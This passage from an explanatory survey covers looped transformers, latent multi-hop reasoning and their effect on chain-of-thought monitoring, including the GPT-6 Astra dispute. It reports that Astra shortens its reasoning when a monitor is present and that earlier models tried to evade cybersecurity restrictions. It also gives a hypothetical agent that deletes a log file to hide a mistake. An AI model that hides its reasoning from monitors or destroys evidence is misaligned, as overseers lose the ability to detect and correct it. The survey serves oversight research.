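Massoli and colleagues tested whether each loop advances the reasoning chain in small looped models. They used Kohli and colleagues' released models, which store their facts in the weights. They trained simple classifiers to read entities from the hidden states, and the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain.

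They then took a ten-hop question and replaced only the part of the hidden state that encodes the latest bridge entity with the corresponding part from a question that had reached a different entity. If the model uses this entity, it should continue the chain from the new one. When they did this in loops 2 to 5, the final answer followed the new chain in 79% to 97% of cases. When the replacement came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. The model therefore uses the bridge entity it has found and largely ignores how it got there, as expected if it performs a chain of lookups.

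One loop can complete more than one hop. After one more loop of four layers, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed to match the replacement, the third had changed in 31% to 71% of cases, and the fourth had hardly changed. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, found a similar pace after training a model with Kohli and colleagues' recipe. The correct answer typically first ranked highest after loop 1 for one-hop questions and after loop 4 for ten-hop questions. The gap between the two highest-scoring answers widened suddenly, by about 6 to 8 logits in a single loop, and most other loops changed it by a small fraction of that.

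Lam-Muir could not read any of the bridge entities through the model's own output layer, although Massoli and colleagues' classifiers found them. The bridge entities may be present in a form that the output layer does not translate into names. Lu and colleagues had little success finding intermediate results in Huginn, and Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Lu's group decoded the states without training classifiers.

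On the cycle task, Sesodia and colleagues showed that the pace adapts to the number of loops. They looked at questions with eight steps in models of the same total depth:

- Two layers looped 16 times usually advanced about one step per loop and finished by loop 12.
- Four layers looped eight times finished by loop 8, sometimes with two steps in one loop.
- Eight layers looped four times took several steps per loop and finished in the last one.

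A looped model therefore doesn't need one loop per hop if its block has enough layers to do several hops per loop. But splitting the depth too coarsely is a problem. A 16-layer block looped twice never learned the task, while the other three mostly succeeded at the same learning rate and total depth.

Storing more facts can slow each hop. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on invented biographies and measured when the details of a person's life became readable. In models with four loops, 95% of the information was available after about 2.0 loops for 20,000 people but only after 3.8 for 100,000. Models with eight loops took 3.9 and 6.7 loops, respectively. A model that spreads one lookup over nearly all its loops would have little room left for a second. But when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer after every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each,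 almost all the information was readable after the first loop in every configuration. The number of facts also did not change how much the models knew by the end. The training objective therefore seems to determine whether the first loop finishes a lookup, leaving later loops free for the next one.

### When extra loops do harm

More loops help until the model finishes the chain. After that, they can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct answer led its strongest competitor. In every model, the lead grew for several loops, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower on longer chains, so extra loops could most easily spoil the answers to the hardest questions. The model with random loop counts gained nothing on long chains from running more than 15 loops. Ouro 1.4B also did worse on two-hop questions after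 loop 4 than after loop 3, although it was trained with four loops.

Stopping at the right time would avoid the problem, but that requires a way to detect when the model has finished. One rule, from Huginn, is to stop when the output barely changes from one loop to the next. Kohli and colleagues found that this often stopped the model too early, because its output can stay nearly the same while it is still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring the model to be confident in its answer. Lam-Muir's results suggest why stability isn't enough. If the bridge entities never appear in the output, the output may look unchanged while the model is still working through the chain.

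Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, show that training can determine whether a model retains an answer it has computed. Their prompts give the rules of a small machine, such as "in state A, input 0 leads to state B and outputs 1", followed by up to 32 inputs. The model must report the machine's final state and output. Each loop processes one more input, so the answer to a 32-input problem appears at loop 32.

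Models trained to be right only about the last input were correct in every test case at loop 32, but in only 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. Training had not required them to keep an answer after finding it. The researchers then checked the answer at a randomly chosen input in each training example, instead of always the last. If the check falls on input 10, the model finds the answer at loop 10 but has to produce it at loop 32, so it must preserve it for 22 loops. With this change, accuracy at loop 64 was 99.8%. Varying the number of loops during training also helped, raising accuracy at loop 64 from 30% to 86% with the same average number of loops. This agrees with the slower decline that Kohli and colleagues saw in models trained with random loop counts.

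A position's answer can be readable before other positions can use it. Zhou and colleagues froze each position's hidden state at the loop where its answer first became readable and let the other positions continue. Even in models that preserved their answers well, accuracy on the last input fell to between 4% and 6%. Accuracy recovered when they froze the states four loops later. Letting each position halt as soon as it has an answer, an idea that goes back to Universal Transformers, could therefore stop a chain before the next position has what it needs. Kohli and colleagues' rule avoids this risk by stopping the whole model at once. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' plain looped model, the output layer could read the bridge entities but the second loop often could not use them.

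Another remedy changes how the loops connect. In most looped models, the result of each loop replaces the previous state, so an error in one loop can wipe out earlier progress. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, measured this effect on very hard Sudoku puzzles in TRM, a looped model with 7 million weights. TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after 468 layers of computation but 58.1% after 1,872. It lost the correct answer to 19.7% of the puzzles it had solved within the next 36 rounds of looping.

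Their model, InfiLoop, takes only part of each new result:

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t · (z_t − h_(t−1))

Here z_t is what the latest loop produced, and h_t is the state that the next loop receives. A learned score sets γ_t between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the new result replaces the old state, as in an ordinary loop, and at γ = 0.05 the state moves a twentieth of the way toward the new result. The model learned to take small steps during unsuccessful search, take a large step when a loop completed the solution, and barely change the state afterward. After the same 1,872 layers, InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the puzzles, and every puzzle it solved was still solved 36 rounds later. With its full training setup and more loops, it reached 97.9%.

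Holding on to partial results helps in Sudoku, since a correctly filled cell stays correct. In a chain of facts, the model has to replace one entity with the next at the position where it does the lookups, so a rule that resists change could slow it down. Li and colleagues did not test InfiLoop on multi-hop questions.

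## 2026: looped layers in a deployed model and reasoning that leaves no text

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which loops some of its layers, according to press reports. Until then, researchers had studied looping mainly in small or experimental models, chiefly to see whether it improved accuracy. Astra's release also raised a question about oversight, because a model that can chain more steps inside its layers has less need to write them down, and the people who supervise AI systems rely partly on reading what the models write.

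### Why depth matters for oversight

Developers often use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective at finding misbehavior than checking only actions and outputs. OpenAI also found that monitoring works better when a model thinks for longer.

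Suppose an agent is about to hide a mistake. It has to recognize that a log file records its actions, infer that deleting the file would remove the evidence, and choose the command to delete it. If the model can't chain these steps in one pass through its layers, it has to write some of them down, and a monitor can read them before the command runs. If it can chain them, the monitor may see no evidence of the plan before the command itself.

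Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their measure, opaque serial depth, to make this argument precise. For a function f, such as the one a neural network computes, they define

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

opaque serial depth = maximum, over readable points u, of depth(f_u)

The function f_u computes point u from the readable points just before it. In an ordinary model, where every token is a readable point, f_u is a single pass through the layers.

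The minimum covers only circuits of limited size. Without a limit, a circuit could store the right output for every possible input in a giant table, so even a very serial computation would look shallow. Sheffield and colleagues set the limit at 10^26 elementary operations.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth by following the network's own operations. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and a nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition to combine four numbers, and a nonlinear function, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

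### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking only at that point. The other is to ask what training optimized the point for. If training taught the model to imitate human text there, the words at that point probably keep roughly their usual meanings.

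Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into rules that anyone can apply before training starts. The model must have learned from human-readable material to produce the text. Later training must not add outputs that have no such origin, and developers must not modify the model to read the text as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break these rules, even if it makes the reasoning hard to follow in practice. Low depth limits how much a model can compute between words, but it therefore doesn't guarantee that the words are clear or honest.

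Google's DiffusionGemma writes by refining a whole block of text over several steps, and it passes vectors as well as words from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth of at most 608,016 if people can't read what passes between the steps. That is 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model (21,235), which writes one token at a time. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

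Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, the depth of all the loops counts in the looped model Ouro. Ouro can predict a word after every loop, but the end of a loop doesn't qualify as a readable point because the full hidden state continues into the next loop alongside the prediction. DiscoLoop's added embedding also fails their test. It is a weighted mix of several words' embeddings, and they exclude such mixes because nothing in ordinary text corresponds to them.

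### Working the measure for three designs

The 30-layer toy model has a depth of 2,400, or 80 per layer, and looping it twice doubles this figure.

With back attention, the longest path is 51 layers plus the added attention step. The layers contribute 4,080, or 80 each. The added step has no feed-forward block, which makes it shallower than a full layer, but it attends to the states of nine layers (22 to 30) instead of one. Summing nine times as many terms takes up to four more rounds of addition, so the step adds at most 84. The total is at most 4,164, about 1.7 times the ordinary model's depth.

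| Design | Layers on the longest unreadable path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 30 layers | 30 | 2,400 |
| Back attention | 51, plus 1 attention step | at most 4,164 |
| Looped twice | 60 | 4,800 |
| Looped four times | 120 | 9,600 |
| Looped twice with a shared cache, after 1,000 tokens | about 30,000 | about 2.4 million |

For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text with a depth above 17,000.

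The last row differs so much because of how the model stores its keys and values. Normally, each loop reads only the keys and values that the same loop produced at earlier tokens, so the depth stays the same however much the model writes. With the memory-saving cache of Huang and colleagues, every loop reads the last loop's keys and values instead. In the toy model, layer 10 in the first loop at a new token reads what layer 10 produced in the second loop at the previous token. Layer 10 of the new token's second loop comes 30 layers later, and the next token reads its output. Each token thus adds 30 layers to a path that doesn't pass through written text.

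Sheffield and colleagues point out that Geiping and colleagues proposed a cache of this kind, and that it makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Depth grows the same way in the Feedback Transformer.

A model may have a long computational path available without using it. Huang and colleagues trained their model's states to settle, so later loops may add little that the next token could build on. But limiting the number of loops per token doesn't necessarily limit how much reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

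The measure also doesn't reflect which facts the layers store, so two models of equal depth can perform very differently on latent multi-hop questions, as Kohli and colleagues found when they compared looped and ordinary models.

### What researchers asked developers to do

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, called CoT monitorability promising but possibly fragile. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it, and the choice of architecture is one such decision. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers file this report with the EU's AI Office.

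Later papers were more specific about architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it. Sheffield and colleagues asked companies to track and report depth. Where the architecture is secret, they suggested reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, because estimates of absolute depth vary with how hard someone looks for a shallower circuit.

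### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Fortune (2026), the concern was that part of the model's reasoning would no longer be in natural language, making it much harder for people to monitor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, objected to the reporting. Several colleagues also objected, saying that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He added that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two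 of GPT-4's in depth.

That limit could allow a larger increase over Astra's predecessor than over GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in any of these models, but suppose GPT-4 had 120 and Astra's predecessor had 80. Astra could then run up to 240 layers in sequence, for example by looping 60 layers four times. That is twice GPT-4's depth and three times the predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues, who include the Astra critic Ryan Greenblatt, consider a twofold or threefold increase possible. Depth has barely grown in open-weight models in recent years, so they regard even a doubling through looping as equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

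Pachocki's statement also leaves open whether the figure includes paths that run from token to token through a shared cache, and whether Astra's loops reuse stored facts. Such reuse is the advantage of looping that matters most for multi-hop questions. If Astra's loops do reuse facts, it could chain more of them than an ordinary model of equal depth.

According to the essay, OpenAI probably kept the number of loops below the practical maximum, but the design is a step toward models that do more of their reasoning without visible text.

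### What OpenAI found in its own tests

OpenAI's tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in the system card, its safety report on the model, that Astra can shorten its chain of thought disproportionately when a chain-of-thought monitor is present. OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company didn't explain how it would define the limit. OpenAI released the model partly because Astra was less likely than earlier models to try to evade its cybersecurity restrictions.

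Extra depth can let a model skip written steps and still answer correctly, but whether it skips more of them when monitored also depends on what it learned in training. The system card's finding is therefore evidence about Astra's behavior as well as its capacity.

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said that the decline in monitorability came from models becoming more intelligent, not from architectural changes. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but write that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

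### Raschka's case against blaming the loops

Raschka (2026), who writes widely read guides to language models, argues in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that looping doesn't explain the shorter reasoning. He points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written text. It adds computation in the hidden states before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. He accepts that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but says that making the model bigger would have the same effect.

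He also offers a simpler explanation for short reasoning. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less reasoning text. His example, from a Chinese translation of the article in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna needs 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

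Raschka is right about the mechanism, and his argument is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as proof of hidden reasoning. But a monitor can't tell from token counts whether steps are missing from the text. A model may write less because it stops making false starts, in which case its text can still contain all the steps that lead to its answer. It may also write less because it does several of those steps in its hidden states, and then the text omits them.

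Size and looping also increase depth at different rates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662 and Gemma 3 1B at most 4,490. The larger model's upper bound is 2.6 times as high, with about 27 times the weights. Raschka's comparison is right about the direction of the effect, but running an existing block a third time raises its depth by half without adding any weights.

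### Measuring what a model can do without text

Tests of no-CoT capability are more direct evidence than reasoning length. The tester tells the model to answer immediately and measures how hard a problem it can solve. The model writes no reasoning, so making fewer written mistakes can't raise its score.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak, uses this measure, no-CoT capability, as one of two proxies for monitorability. The other is CoT controllability, or how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains, for example by leaving out a topic when told to. A model with high no-CoT capability doesn't need to write its reasoning down, and one with high controllability could leave out what a monitor is looking for.

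The researchers studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models had generated. The first two affected what models can do silently, and the last two affected how well they control their text:

- Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without CoT.
- Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without CoT.
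- Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase CoT controllability.

They call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

The perplexity result fits what language models learn in pretraining. Writers often leave out the steps behind a word. A text may mention "Mozart's mother's spouse" and then name Leopold without saying who the mother was. A model lowers its perplexity by giving "Leopold" a high probability, and one way to do that is to identify the mother, the bridge entity, internally. Better prediction of ordinary text should therefore bring some improvement in latent reasoning, whatever the architecture.

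Korbak had attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, and the study's perplexity result partly supports him. But the study also found that architecture can matter, at least for no-CoT capability. Both can be true if the architectural changes that improved no-CoT capability were not the ones in Astra, or if they contributed little to its overall decline in monitorability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on December 2, 2026. In the institute's tests of unreleased frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make models monitorable and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

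One study tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working (no-CoT). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model works, and they are a poor guide to the number of steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model that recognizes the right approach immediately may need only a short chain of calculations. Training on similar problems could also help the model. So a nearly sevenfold increase in minutes doesn't imply a sevenfold increase in serial steps, and it is compatible with Pachocki's statement about depth.

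### Separating looping from scale and training

The institute's result doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because Astra is newer and generally stronger than earlier models and differs from them in more than its architecture. If better pretraining alone improves reasoning without CoT, as the perplexity finding suggests, some of Astra's lead would exist without loops.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with its later no-CoT capability, and argues that architectural improvements can raise that capability further. To try to subtract the part of Astra's no-CoT capability that perplexity predicts, one can draw a line through the results of earlier models and check whether Astra lies above it.

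The choice of models for fitting the line makes a large difference. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three older models have pretraining scores of 1, 2 and 3, where a higher score means lower perplexity, and can solve 1-, 2- and 3-minute problems respectively without CoT. A new model has a score of 4 and can solve 10-minute problems. A line fitted to the older models predicts 4 minutes, so the new model is 6 minutes above it. Including the new model in the fit raises the prediction to 8.2 minutes and shrinks the excess to 1.8 minutes.

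According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the problem with OpenAI's own fit is that it includes Astra, which makes the model look as if it follows the trend. When draganover fitted the line without Astra, the model was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another.

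If these figures are right, perplexity alone doesn't explain Astra's ability. They are hard to convert into minutes, though, because when the older models lie very close to the line, even a modest excess amounts to many standard deviations. The excess also includes the effects of everything about Astra that its perplexity doesn't capture, including its reinforcement learning and any other changes to its design. Looping is the obvious candidate, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the others.

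Outside researchers also have trouble measuring this. Users can't turn off reasoning in some commercial models, which caused Greenblatt's difficulty with Gemini 3 Pro. According to Barlark, draganover excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions, and counted an answer as wrong if the model had reasoned first. Counting those answers as wrong can understate what the model can do without written reasoning.

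A cleaner test would train looped, shallow and deep models on the same data, as Saunshi and colleagues did using models with up to 1 billion weights, and compare them without CoT. OpenAI can run such comparisons on far larger models. Its finding that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning comes closest to a result at that scale.

### Reading the states between loops

A looped model's extra depth would matter less for oversight if people could read what the model computes between tokens. Looped models seem well suited to this, because the state returns to the same point in the network after every loop and the model's output layer can turn it into words. Ouro's training optimized the next-token prediction after each loop, so these words should at least be sensible guesses.

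*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour research project, decoded Huginn's states with the logit lens, which applies the output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the computation. In some cases, the decoded words changed from a wrong answer to a better one over successive loops. A monitor could use this to see that the answer changed, but not why. Lu and colleagues' larger study of Huginn also gave mixed results, because the readings depended on the decoder.

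Trained classifiers reveal more. Massoli and colleagues used them to follow a chain from one bridge entity to the next, but they trained the classifiers on an invented world with a known list of entities. A monitor for misbehavior in a deployed model doesn't have such a list, because no one knows in advance which ideas will matter.

Loop states also yield little text. A model that loops four times produces four sets of guesses per token, each a list of single words with their probabilities, whereas a written chain of thought can contain a goal, a plan and a reason in sentences. Even if people could read the loop states perfectly, they might need a second system to assemble the fragments into something a person could check.

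Researchers disagree about how much such methods can reveal. Engels and colleagues argue that they can often work out what the vectors passed between DiffusionGemma's steps encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this research but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect the methods to become less effective as models grow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question test suggests a way to settle the matter for a particular model. The states between loops would count as readable if people could reliably use them to answer questions about the model's reasoning, even questions chosen to expose gaps. The model's opaque depth would then fall to roughly that of a single loop, much as DiffusionGemma's falls from 28.6 to 1.1 times that of its counterpart.
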